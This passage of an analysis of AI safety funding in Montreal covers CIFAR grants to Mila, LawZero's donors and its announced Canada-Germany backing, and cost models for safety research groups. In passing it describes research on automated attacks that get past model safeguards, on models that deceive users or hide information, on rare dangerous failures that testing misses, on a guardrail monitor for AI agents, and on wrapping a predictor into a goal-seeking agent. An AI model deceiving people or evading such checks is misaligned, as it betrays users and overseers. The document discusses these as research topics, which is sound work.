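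The unannounced money could matter a lot to Mila. If CIFAR still has $22.8 million to award by March 2029, that averages $7.6 million a year from April 2026. Mila's researchers would get about $2.3 million a year if they won 30% of it, which is roughly their share of the national chairs, though they have won a much smaller share so far.

### The six awards at Mila

Five of the first ten Catalyst Grants involved Mila, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). The sixth award is from the March 2026 round, reported in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). Several awards are shared with researchers elsewhere, and CIFAR doesn't publish how the teams divide the money, so the last column assumes an equal split among the people listed.

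| Mila researchers | Subject | Whole award ($) | Estimated Mila share ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Finding the hidden reasons behind AI outputs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Gauthier Gidel | Automated attacks that expose weaknesses in language models | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Jackie Chi Kit Cheung | Programmers' control over AI coding tools | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Foutse Khomh | Safety checks for AI in robots, coding and driving | 100,000 | 33,000 |
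| Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung | Protecting databases of facts from false entries | 100,000 | 67,000 |
| Jean-François Godbout and Taylor Lynn Curtis | Misinformation and AI literacy | Up to 140,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | Up to 640,000 | 390,000 |

Bengio's project is the clearest case of narrow safety research. It uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many plausible explanations instead of just one. The project aims to train an AI system to work out why people say what they say, check those explanations, and eventually serve as a guardrail that monitors AI agents. This is close to Scientist AI, LawZero's main project.

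Gidel's work arguably counts too. An automated attacker can try far more ways of getting past a model's safeguards than a human tester can, and the developer can then train the model to resist them. This helps against ordinary misuse as well as severe harm. The other four projects are mostly about reliability or false information.

On a strict reading, $100,000 of the money is for narrow safety research, or $200,000 on a generous one. A Catalyst Grant lasts one year and can support up to two postdoctoral researchers, which leaves little for anything else. Unless CIFAR has extended the first five grants, most of Mila's known safety money ran out around June 2026, leaving Godbout's project, with an estimated Mila share of $20,000 a year.

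Mila took part in five of the first ten awards but only one of the next fourteen. Part of the drop is due to the March 2026 round, which required a lead from the social sciences or humanities, while most of Mila's researchers are computer scientists. Mila's low participation in the Alignment Project is harder to explain.

### Canada's part in the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Canada joined in July 2025 with $1 million from CAISI, paid through CIFAR. Other backers include Amazon's cloud computing business and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. The fund was worth $29 million, according to the Government of Canada (2025), so Canada contributed about 3%, assuming the total includes its $1 million.

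*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four awards made with the Canadian money, two to Amii researchers at the University of Alberta and two to researchers at the University of Toronto, one of whom belongs to the Vector Institute. None went to Mila, although Bengio is on the fund's advisory board.

The four awards cost $660,000 for their first year. CIFAR can extend each for a second year, but at the same rate the $1 million would cover only two full extensions, because extending all four would bring the total to $1.32 million. Researchers also get computing resources and expert support through the project, and these may be worth as much to them as the cash.

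This round had a narrower subject than the others, so its research is closer to narrow safety. Linglong Kong is studying whether extra training can correct a model that deceives people, or whether such a model needs a more basic safeguard. Bei Jiang is working on very rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would probably conclude that the model is safe. Jiang plans to estimate such risks with statistical methods designed for rare events.

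### Chairs and the IVADO award

Some of Mila's safety researchers also receive funding that is not earmarked for safety. Bengio, Cheung, Gidel, Khomh and Tang hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which averaged $114,000 a year as of May 2026. At that average, the five chairs are worth about $570,000 a year, more than the five researchers' safety grants.

Counting all of that as safety money would probably overstate the total, because a professor with one safety grant may spend most of their chair funding on other research. But winning a CAISI award is a crude test of who works on safety, since it misses people who never applied or were rejected. AJung Moon's research on safeguards for robots, for example, isn't in the table of awards.

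The largest related sum is IVADO's seven-year federal research grant, awarded to the Université de Montréal. ISED's *Government Of Canada Invests in Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) gives the total as more than $124 million, an average of about $17.7 million a year. The grant comes from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which holds a competition every seven years and divided $1.4 billion among 11 university projects in this round.

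The project is called R3AI, for robust, reasoning and responsible AI. Work on robustness or on how AI systems reason could help with safety. But according to the announcement, researchers will also apply it to discovering new molecules, improving health systems and addressing climate change. A chemist who uses a reliable model to search for drugs would fit the award without doing any safety research.

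Mila's share of the award isn't public. Some of it may be among the government grants that Mila's lobbying registration leaves unexplained, and some probably stays with Mila's professors at their universities.

### An estimate in three tiers

The first tier of this estimate is money reserved for safety that went to researchers at Mila. The second adds funding for chairs held by safety researchers, and the third adds funding for everything a government has labelled responsible AI.

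| Entry | What is known | What the middle estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI awards | The researchers; the value of the first five awards and the maximum for the sixth | Equal shares within teams; CIFAR paid the awards in full |
| Chairs | Five of the award winners hold chairs | Average value; all of it spent on safety |
| IVADO award | More than $124 million over seven years | One third goes to Mila or its researchers |
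| Quebec's general grant | Mila received $7.2 million, and ministers described the funding as support for responsible AI | All of it counts |

The yearly amounts below assume that all six CAISI awards were running at once, as they probably were in spring 2026. Five of them provide $350,000 a year to Mila's researchers and Godbout's provides $20,000.

| $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
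| CAISI awards | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| **Tier 1: reserved for safety** | **0.20** | **0.37** | **0.57** |
| Chairs held by safety researchers | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| **Tier 2: tier 1 plus chairs** | **0.49** | **0.94** | **2.15** |
| IVADO award | 1.8 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Quebec's general grant | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| **Tier 3: tier 2 plus responsible AI** | **2.3** | **14.0** | **18.2** |

The low case includes only Bengio's and Gidel's grants, half the value of the five chairs and a tenth of the IVADO award. The high case includes all six CAISI awards in full, ten chairs at the first-phase average of $158,000 a year and half of the IVADO award. The figures exclude the AI Safety studio, whose public funding, if any, is unknown, and some smaller grants. For example, CIFAR lists earlier awards for responsible AI to two Mila professors, Golnoosh Farnadi and Dhanya Sridhar, who work on auditing and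 fairness. Those awards might add a little to the third tier.

The first tier's estimate is the most reliable, and even its high end equals only 1% of Mila's $57.2 million income. This comparison only shows scale, since CIFAR may pay the grants to universities rather than to Mila. The second tier depends on how professors spend their time, which only they could report.

The third tier is 15 times the second in the middle case, and almost all of the difference comes from two large sums with very broad purposes. Depending on the figure chosen, governments could appear to spend heavily on safety at Mila ($14 million a year) or to neglect it ($370,000). The second tier is probably the best guide to what public money pays for now, although it includes a good deal of work on reliability and misinformation.

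### Should governments reserve money for safety?

One view is that governments should give good scientists flexible money and let them decide what matters. Bengio, for example, held a CIFAR chair and was already leading the international report on AI safety before CIFAR made its first safety award. When CAISI launched, Valérie Pisano said that "many researchers at Mila" were working on these issues, so that work had begun without CAISI's money. Officials writing an earmark in 2017 would probably have chosen a subject other than safety, because few people in government were worried about advanced AI then.

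The other view is that money without a safety condition ends up serving commercial goals. ISED, for instance, lists its direct funding for the institutes under commercialization. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute for Public Policy, told the Globe and Mail that the strategy seemed focused mostly on adoption, "and then worrying about the tough stuff later".

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ISED has reserved the institutes' direct funding for work with businesses. It shows only that governments get the commercial work they pay for. A fairer test would be how researchers use the money they control. About 45 Mila professors hold chairs, and five of them (about 11%) have won a CAISI award. That share is low if advanced AI is as dangerous as Bengio believes, but quite high for a field that had hardly any dedicated public funding in Canada before 2024.

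Bengio isn't a typical case. He was one of the most famous computer scientists in the world when he turned to safety, so he didn't have to worry about his next job. A new professor needs publications, students and often a company partner. Flexible money lets that professor move into safety, but the salaries and prestige are mostly outside it. Even Bengio set up a separate organization, LawZero, to do the work on a large scale. According to the Government of Canada's strategy, LawZero is a non-profit to protect its research from market and political pressure.

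If an earmark defines safety broadly, researchers can get the money for work they would have done anyway. Someone who already studies errors in databases can present them as a safety risk, often truthfully. CAISI's safety awards have also funded tools for courtrooms. The Alignment Project did better at funding narrow research because it defined its subject more tightly, but that can exclude good ideas that don't fit the definition yet.

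The length of an award probably matters as much as whether it is earmarked for safety. A professor who designs faster image models and is thinking about studying deception in AI would have to learn a new literature, recruit different students and accept a year or two with fewer papers. A one-year safety grant of $100,000 hardly makes that worthwhile, but a chair worth a similar amount each year for five years does, even though it isn't reserved for safety.

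The case for flexible money is fairly strong for individual professors, but much weaker for a permanent team of engineers or for experiments that need a lot of computing power. Money reserved for safety would help those most, but CIFAR's published awards so far are all for individual projects, and none lasts longer than two years.

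## Philanthropic, foreign and new government money for safety research in Montreal

Private donors have probably paid for more of the dedicated safety research at Mila than governments have. Mila raised nearly $2 million in donations in 2024–25 for Bengio's work on AI safety and policy. CIFAR's safety awards to Mila's researchers, by comparison, peaked at an estimated $370,000 a year.

One likely source of the donations is Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. In 2024, it reportedly gave US$2 million over two years. That is about $1.4 million a year, or around 70% of the donations Mila secured, at roughly the mid-2025 exchange rate of $1.37 to the US dollar. If both figures are right, they probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

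A grant of that size could pay for about 11 engineers at $120,000 each, and they wouldn't need a business partner first. But the money would last only two years, no longer than the CIFAR awards.

Mila may now find it harder to raise donations for safety research. Since June 2025, donors who want to support Bengio's safety work have been able to give to LawZero instead, and Coefficient Giving was among the first to do so.

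### LawZero's first donors

LawZero started with about US$30 million in donations. Its donors included Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, which is associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also donated.

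Bengio expected the US$30 million to last about 18 months. LawZero had 15 employees then, so that was roughly US$1.3 million a year per employee, more than salaries alone can explain. Some of the money was for hiring more people, and LawZero has since said that it spends most of its money on computing.

The computing is for Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no goals or memory. If a user asks it a question, it should estimate how likely each answer is to be correct instead of choosing one. LawZero plans to label the system's training data so that it can tell facts from opinions, and to avoid rewarding it for the effects its answers have in the world. One part of the system would propose explanations and another would judge them.

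Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Suppose an AI agent at a power company is about to change the settings on a transformer. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the change does harm, and block it if the estimate exceeded a limit set by the company, such as 1%. A lower limit would stop more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones. Finding out whether the estimates are accurate is expensive, because LawZero has to train and test large models.

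In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, which brought LawZero's total funding to more than US$35 million (LawZero, 2025). LawZero didn't disclose the size of the grant (Hemmadi, 2025), but it was probably about US$5 million, assuming nobody else gave much that summer. LawZero (2025) mentioned drug discovery as a possible use of the technology. The foundation wants to use AI to reduce poverty and improve health, so its reasons for giving go well beyond AI safety.

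NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero in July 2026. LawZero (2026) said it would use them to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI, but didn't give their value.

| Date | Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Private donors | About US$30 million | Raised |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed; probably about US$5 million | Awarded |
| February 2026 | Canada | None given | Letter of intent |
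| July 2026 | NVIDIA | Computing of undisclosed value | Donated |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to $300 million | Announced |

At the rate Bengio described, the launch money would last until about December 2026, and the Gates grant would add about three months. LawZero had doubled its staff to about 30 by February 2026, which would use up the money faster, but NVIDIA's donation would make it last longer. Either way, LawZero probably needed a large new funder by early 2027. That made the government money very useful when it came, and may have made it hard for LawZero to refuse conditions.

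### From a letter of intent to $300 million

The award grew out of a digital alliance that Canada and Germany announced in December 2025. The alliance had little to do with safety at first. Its first product was to be a joint declaration encouraging businesses to commercialize and adopt AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025).

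Evan Solomon and the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed that declaration in Munich on February 14, 2026. The signed version named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation. They also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is meant to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

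Five days later, at an event in New Delhi, Solomon said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero couldn't yet say how much money it wanted. Ottawa and LawZero were reportedly discussing more than $100 million.

On September 16, 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. LawZero plans to use the money to hire more scientists, open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Only part of the computing will be in Canada (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). The rest could be in Germany, but that's a guess.

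Yoon puts Canada's share at $150 million, which leaves up to $150 million for Germany. The split looks even, although each government could pay less than its maximum.

It's unclear how many years the $300 million has to last. Over three years, it would be $100 million a year, more than three and a half times the yearly rate at which LawZero planned to spend its launch money. Over five years, it would be $60 million a year, a little more than double that rate, and over ten years it would be $30 million a year, hardly an increase.

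LawZero's hiring plans are a weak clue to how long the award lasts. In February Solomon said LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff, though another report that month gave a target of more than 100 within a year. If each employee costs about $200,000 a year, 200 of them would cost $40 million. If the award lasts five years, that would be two thirds of the yearly government money, so computing couldn't be LawZero's main expense unless other donors paid for much of it. If the award lasts three years, LawZero would have $60 million a year left for computing. So the award may be fairly short, or LawZero may be expecting more donors or slower hiring.

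The $300 million is best described as announced. LawZero (2026) called it "a commitment of up to $300M", and Riehl wrote that LawZero had "secured" the money, but neither phrase shows that anyone had signed a funding agreement. A letter of intent normally doesn't oblige a government to pay. Fortin wrote on the day of the announcement that the two countries "will grant" the money, which suggests they hadn't paid it yet. It is unclear whether they have signed agreements or paid anything since.

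If Ottawa uses a contribution agreement, the federal register should eventually list the amount, dates and expected results, as it does for Mila. Germany would presumably need its own agreement, so one government could start paying well before the other.

The source of Canada's share is also hard to identify. None of the ten new measures with stated amounts in AI for All is for LawZero. The government may be using a broader programme or money from outside the strategy. If the money is from outside the strategy, total federal spending on AI is higher than the strategy's headline figure.

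### How much of this reaches Mila

LawZero is a Canadian non-profit incorporated in May 2025, so it can hire people, sign contracts and receive grants without involving Mila. Incubating LawZero doesn't entitle Mila to a share of the $300 million.

In practice, LawZero and Mila are closely connected. Riehl says many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, and Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, sits on LawZero's board. LawZero calls Mila its "operating partner", which probably means Mila provides services such as office space or administration, although LawZero hasn't explained the arrangement in its announcements.

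Mila and LawZero were closer still before LawZero became a corporation. If Mila's financial year ends in March, as the governments' do, all of its 2024–25 spending on LawZero, about $2.6 million, came before LawZero legally existed. In that case, Mila must have handled the money itself, and some of the donations it secured for Bengio that year may have paid for LawZero's early work.

LawZero could pay Mila for services or fund joint projects with Mila's professors, but neither is among the purposes the two governments announced. Service fees would also do little for Mila's research, because a fee that only covers the cost of an office leaves no money for research.

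Computing could be a more valuable connection between Mila and LawZero. Mila has announced a "Sovereign AI Research Hub" with 5C and Hypertec, the same companies that will work with LawZero, alongside a $250 million campus in the LaSalle district of Montreal. In Mila's announcement, Christine Fréchette, then Quebec's economy minister, described these as private investments. LawZero may use the same buildings, or even the same machines. If LawZero becomes a large customer, the companies might be able to offer Mila better prices. But sharing a supplier doesn't give Mila's students any right to use LawZero's computers.

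The award could also draw people away from Mila. A LawZero with 100 or 200 employees would need experienced machine learning researchers, and Mila is the obvious place in Montreal to find them. A professor who moved to LawZero full time would do more safety research but might stop taking students. But having a large potential employer nearby would make it less risky for doctoral students to choose safety as their subject. Over several years, this could help safety research at Mila more than any fees LawZero pays.

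### Insulation from two governments

LawZero's non-profit status is supposed to keep it "insulated from market and government pressures", which is harder to believe when two governments supply most of its money. If they pay the full $300 million, they will have provided about 86% of LawZero's known cash funding since its launch, and private donors about 14%. (This leaves out NVIDIA's donation, which has no published value.)

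Being a non-profit protects LawZero from some kinds of pressure. It has no shareholders who could demand that it sell Scientist AI before the system is ready, and nobody can buy control of it on the stock market. The board it announced in January 2026 had no serving politicians or officials. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and its members include Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

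None of this helps much against a funder that can stop paying. Even without a threat from a minister, LawZero's managers would know that 150 jobs depended on the next renewal, and might wait until after it to publish something awkward.

For now, the governments and LawZero want many of the same things. Ottawa and Berlin want advanced AI that doesn't depend on American companies, and LawZero wants to do its research outside those companies. Solomon described the award as a way to build AI "responsibly, and on Canadian terms", a description Bengio could probably accept.

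LawZero and Ottawa are more likely to disagree when safety conflicts with the AI industry's interests. Ottawa wants far more businesses to adopt AI, and has committed about $240 million to support Cohere, which builds AI models. If LawZero tested a Cohere model and found that it hid information from its users, publishing the result would serve LawZero's mission but embarrass Ottawa, one of its two largest funders.

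Bengio might publish anyway, since he held a federally funded chair for years while signing open letters that warned about the technology the same government was promoting. His reputation would also make it risky for Ottawa to punish him openly. But a chair pays for a small research group, and a professor who loses one still has a university job, which is security that LawZero's other employees wouldn't have.

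Funding from two governments is somewhat safer than funding from one. If Ottawa withdrew its money after an unwelcome report, LawZero could still have half of its government funding. But if either government's agreement requires the other to pay its share, LawZero could lose both contributions if one withdraws. An election could lead to a withdrawal even if neither government objected to LawZero's work.

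LawZero's launch donations also had to be renewed or replaced after about 18 months, and a few rich donors can change their priorities faster than a government can change a signed contract. NVIDIA's donation may be more awkward for a laboratory that wants to avoid market pressure, because NVIDIA earns most of its money from the AI boom. The donation's value hasn't been published, so it's hard to judge how much LawZero depends on it.

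The terms of its funding agreements will affect LawZero's independence more than its non-profit status does. A five-year agreement that let LawZero choose its projects and publish without permission would leave it fairly free. If funding were instead renewed each year according to how many Canadian companies used Scientist AI, LawZero would gradually become a product developer. Such an agreement is plausible because ISED already pays Mila mainly for results that involve businesses and other partners.

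### Is it too much for one laboratory?

Canada's $150 million is about 36 times the total value of the safety awards CIFAR had published by March 2026, and more than everything Ottawa has announced for CAISI. It all goes to one organization with one main research idea, Scientist AI. If that idea proves impractical, Canada will have spent most of its safety money on an approach that did not work.

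Spreading the money more widely would reduce that risk. A tenth of Canada's share would pay for about 26 five-year research chairs at the average value of the May 2026 awards. The professors holding them could try approaches that LawZero has no plans to pursue, and some could check whether LawZero's results hold up.

But small grants can't replace a large laboratory, because each researcher has a separate small budget. Even 50 of CIFAR's $100,000 safety grants wouldn't let anyone train a large model with a new design from scratch. Canada also has a limited number of people who could use the money well. $150 million would pay for 1,500 of these grants for one year, and the country probably has far fewer than 1,500 safety researchers.

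The choice of LawZero is easier to defend than the way the governments seem to have made it. CIFAR scores safety proposals against published criteria, but LawZero's award seems to have come out of talks with ministers, starting with the declaration in Munich and the letter of intent. LawZero might well have won an open competition, since hardly anyone else in Canada could have proposed a project on this scale, but a competition would have given outside experts a formal chance to question the plan and its cost.

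A guardrail protects people only if AI companies install it, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. They might refuse if it made their products slower or blocked too many harmless actions. Canada and Germany could create a first group of users by requiring something like it in the AI systems their governments buy. Even if no one used the guardrail, the research could still be useful, for instance by showing other laboratories how to train a model that gives honest probabilities.

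A more basic worry is that people may be able to turn a system without goals into one that pursues them. If Scientist AI can accurately predict the results of actions, someone could ask it about thousands of possible actions and have a simple program carry out whichever best served a goal. The combination would behave much like the agents LawZero wants to guard against. LawZero can reduce the danger by controlling who uses the full system, but then it matters a good deal whether its funders get access, particularly if either government wants to use the technology for defence.

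The governments could limit their losses by paying in stages, which the words "up to" allow. LawZero might get money for its first computers and scientists, then have to show that Scientist AI's estimates are reliable before it received more. Paying in stages would be a sensible way to spend public money on an unproven idea. It would also give both governments regular opportunities to tell LawZero what to work on.

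## Whether public money alone could pay for safety research at Mila

LawZero's first donors gave it more to spend per year than Mila received from all the public funders in its lobbying registration. SiliconANGLE reported that Bengio expected the US$30 million in launch money to last about 18 months, which works out to US$20 million a year. That is $27.4 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate, compared with $21.2 million in government funding for Mila in the IJF database.

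LawZero's budget is a poor guide to whether Ottawa and Quebec can afford AI safety research, because LawZero trains its own AI systems, which is about the most expensive way to study safety. Four doctoral students cost less than 1% of LawZero's launch budget.

### What a safety group costs

Most of a research group's budget goes on people and computing, so a rough formula is enough:

Yearly cost = (people × pay × 1.25) + (chip-hours × price per hour)

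The 1.25 multiplier adds 25% for benefits, tuition support, travel and desks. This figure is an assumption, since institutions count overhead differently. The formula excludes professors' salaries because universities pay them regardless of what the professors study.

HEC Montréal (2024) offers doctoral students at least $120,000 over four years, or $30,000 a year, plus a tuition waiver and $5,000 for conferences and similar activities. McGill's *Funding and Support* lists a $32,000 stipend for 2026–27 in one health sciences programme. Both are near the top of the range Mila gives its applicants, so $32,000 is a reasonable figure for a doctoral student's annual stipend.

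Postdoctoral pay is harder to estimate. Université de Montréal's *Bourses de recherche postdoctorale Place aux Premiers Peuples de l’UdeM* (2024) describes one general award that pays a salary of $45,000 for up to two years. AI companies compete for people with these skills, so the estimate uses $60,000. The $120,000 for a research engineer is an assumption.

The unit of computing is an hour on one H100, an NVIDIA chip that many laboratories use to train and run AI models. The H100 rental price index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at about US$2.80 an hour in early 2026, or $3.84 Canadian. Rounding up to $4 leaves a little for storage. At that rate, renting one chip all year costs about $35,000, slightly more than a doctoral student's stipend.

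| | University group | Large-model group | Training laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (paid by universities) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Doctoral students | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Engineers and other staff | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of people ($ million) | 0.7 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Chip-hours | 100,000 | 1 million | 17.5 million |
| Cost of computing ($ million) | 0.4 | 4.0 | 70 |
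| **Total per year ($ million)** | **1.1** | **6.7** | **90** |

The laboratory's staff cost $200,000 each, including overhead, because it would have to hire experienced researchers and pay all of them itself.

### A few professors and their students

Each student in the university group has the use of roughly one chip throughout the year. That is enough to study how small models learn to deceive, or to design better tests for larger ones.

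Mila's safety researchers already receive an estimated $940,000 a year in public money through CAISI awards and research chairs. That would cover the people in one focused safety group, and Mila's own cluster could provide the computing. But the money is shared by eight researchers who work on quite different subjects, and they don't necessarily form such a group.

### Experiments on large open models

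The large-model group would work on the biggest models that anyone can download. Suppose one of these models has 400 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and each takes up one byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least five chips. In practice the researchers would use a server with eight, which costs about $280,000 to rent for a year. A million chip-hours would be enough to run 14 of these servers for a year.

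With that much computing, the group could record a model's internal activity when it gives honest and dishonest answers, and train a detector to tell them apart. It could then retrain the model many times to see whether the detector still works. The group also needs permanent engineers, because keeping experiments running across several servers is full-time work and students leave when they graduate.

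This group costs $6.7 million, which is seven times the estimated public money for Mila's safety researchers and nearly 90% of the $7.6 million a year that CIFAR may have left for safety awards across the country.

The group would cost Mila much less if it could use publicly funded computers. Mila's computing agreement in the Government of Canada register averages $4.9 million a year, enough to rent about 1.2 million chip-hours. The group would need four fifths of those hours, which Mila's other 1,200 students would be unlikely to accept. The real share might be smaller, because buying machines is often cheaper than renting them if they stay busy, but it would still be large.

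### Training new models

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In a well-run job, an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $17.5 million.

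The laboratory's $70 million would pay for four such runs a year. It would probably do fewer at full size, but failed runs, smaller experiments and data preparation would use up much of the remaining money.

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and might have 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). The training laboratory is therefore about the size LawZero hopes to be in mid-2027. The laboratory would cost more than four times Mila's reported government funding, and salaries alone would take 94% of that funding.

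### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how much of its $21.2 million in public income Mila would have to spend on safety to pay for each group. It gives three possible shares, first with every funder and then without each of the three largest in turn.

| $ million a year | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funders | 1.06 | 2.12 | 5.31 |
| Without ISED | 0.77 | 1.54 | 3.84 |
| Without Quebec | 0.70 | 1.40 | 3.50 |
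| Without CIFAR | 0.67 | 1.34 | 3.34 |

At a 5% share, Mila could almost pay for the university group, including its computing. At 10%, it could do so even after losing any one funder. No share in the table would pay for the large-model group if it had to rent its own chips. With free computing, that group would cost $2.7 million, which a 25% share would cover in every row but a 10% share would not. No amount in the table comes close to paying for the training laboratory.

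Losing a funder would matter less if Mila could move money freely between purposes, but most of the money comes with conditions. The most flexible part is Quebec's $7.2 million grant, and an amount equal to 25% of Mila's public income would take up nearly three quarters of it.

The large-model group's engineers cost $1.5 million a year with overhead, or about a fifth of the Quebec grant. If Mila lost that grant, it would probably have to find a donor or lay them off. Losing its ISED money might hardly affect them, even though the two losses look similar in the table.

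A doubling of computing prices has very different effects on the three groups:

| | Cost at $4 an hour ($ million) | Cost at $8 an hour ($ million) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 1.1 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Large-model group | 6.7 | 10.7 | 60% |
| Training laboratory | 90 | 160 | 78% |

The university group would still fit within 10% of Mila's public income, but not if Mila also lost funding from CIFAR or Quebec. The large-model group would lose its best route to public funding, because Mila's computing agreement would cover the rental of only about 600,000 chip-hours a year. Machines that Mila had already bought would keep running at the old cost, so the damage would come when Mila had to replace them.

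A doubling of GPU rental prices is quite possible. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices by spring 2026, and two more rises of that size would nearly double the price. But the firm's H100 index had earlier dropped from US$6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about US$2.80 two years later. Newer chips can also make training cheaper. SemiAnalysis puts NVIDIA's B200 at US$3.68 an hour, about 30% more than the H100, and it can train models roughly twice as fast.

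### The case that public money is enough

The costs suggest that governments can pay for academic safety research. Universities already pay the professors, public clusters provide much of the computing, and students aren't expensive. A quarter of Mila's public income would pay for nearly five university groups, including the cost of renting chips.

Canada's awards from the Alignment Project also show that public money can pay for narrow safety research when the funder asks for it. By this estimate, each award would pay for two postdoctoral researchers or four students.

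At Mila, funders have rarely asked. Governments could afford a good university group at Mila, and have mostly chosen to pay for other things.

Officials seem to understand at least part of the problem. ISED lists rising computing costs, international competition for talent and "limited flexible funding" among the pressures on Canada's research institutes. The first two make a safety group more expensive. Limited flexible funding makes it harder for an institute to start one, even when its total budget is large enough.

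A bigger grant wouldn't necessarily help, then. If Ottawa gave Mila another $10 million for open-source AI, the table's 10% level would suggest another $1 million for safety, but the contract might not let Mila spend any of the grant on safety. An extra $1 million from Quebec for general operations could do more for safety research.

### What donors add

Donations to Mila for safety and policy work in 2024–25 were about twice the estimated public money for its safety researchers, so losing those donors could hurt safety research more than losing any one government's funding.

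Supporters of philanthropy say that donors act faster than governments, fund research on questions governments neglect, and protect researchers from political interference. There is good evidence that donors are faster. Bengio began the work that became LawZero in spring 2024, according to Patriquin, and donors had paid for the launch by June 2025. If LawZero had waited for the Canadian and German money, it would have started at least 15 months later.

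CIFAR was quicker with small grants, announcing its first safety awards in June 2025, seven months after CAISI's launch. That wait is fine for a doctorate but long for a team that wants to study an AI model its developer may soon replace.

Still, Mila could move faster without donors paying for everything. The large-model group's ten engineers would cost about $1.4 million for eleven months, the length of the gap between Mila's last two Quebec grants. A one-time donation of that amount could fund a reserve. Mila would use it to start or continue work while waiting for a government's decision, and refill it if the grant allowed Mila to claim earlier costs. A small donation to this reserve could be worth more than a larger one for ordinary projects.

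The argument that donors are needed to fund questions governments neglect has become weaker. CAISI's research programme didn't start with threats to humanity's survival, but public money has since paid for research on deception, and two governments have promised to back LawZero, whose founder talks openly about AI killing people on a huge scale.

Donors may still be needed, especially for research that could embarrass a government funder. A study of whether Ottawa should slow its campaign for AI adoption might cost only $200,000, but ISED would be unlikely to fund it.

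Independence is less of a problem for the university group than for the others because professors, unlike engineers, have university jobs to fall back on. So the public money that seems most likely to compromise researchers is the very large sum that donors would find hardest to replace.

A reserve would also help. Six months of salaries for the 100-person laboratory would cost $10 million, which the donors who gave LawZero US$30 million could afford. Staff would then have time to look for other money after publishing an awkward result, though the laboratory couldn't ignore its funders for long.

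LawZero also hopes to sell products, which would give it income besides government money and donations. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin that the staff would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That's a good attitude for a safety laboratory, but it may be harder to keep if salaries depend on sales. A customer might want a guardrail that blocks harmful actions without slowing its AI agents down, but it would have little reason to pay for research into whether those agents are too dangerous to use at all.

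### Does it take several countries?

Canada could pay for the training laboratory by itself. Torys' *Canada launches AI SCIP* (2026) describes a federal offer of up to $890 million over seven years to build and run a public computing system. That averages $127 million a year, $37 million more than the whole laboratory would cost. But the system is for researchers across the country, and the money is for computing rather than a safety team. At $4 an hour, it would rent about 32 million chip-hours a year, and the laboratory would need more than half of them. The large-model group would need only about 3%, so Mila could much more realistically get computing from the new system than from its own agreement.

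If LawZero cost $90 million a year, Canada's reported $150 million would last about 20 months, and the full $300 million would last three years and four months. Patriquin also reported that LawZero could eventually have well over 300 staff. Even 300 would raise the yearly cost to $130 million, and the $300 million would then last about two years and four months. If the price of computing doubled while the staff stayed at 100, the $300 million would last less than two years.

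Canada could have paid for a laboratory of this size on its own, though sharing the cost with a second country makes the money last longer. Its reasons for working with Germany seem to have been mainly political and economic. The Government of Canada presented the alliance partly as a source of "shared economic benefit".

The argument for funding from several countries is much stronger if safety researchers need models as capable as those of the leading companies. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than US$25 billion in spring 2026. At that rate, the company would take in the equivalent of LawZero's $300 million in a little over three days. Two medium-sized commitments from Canada and Germany can't support a competitor of that size, and it's doubtful that five or six could.

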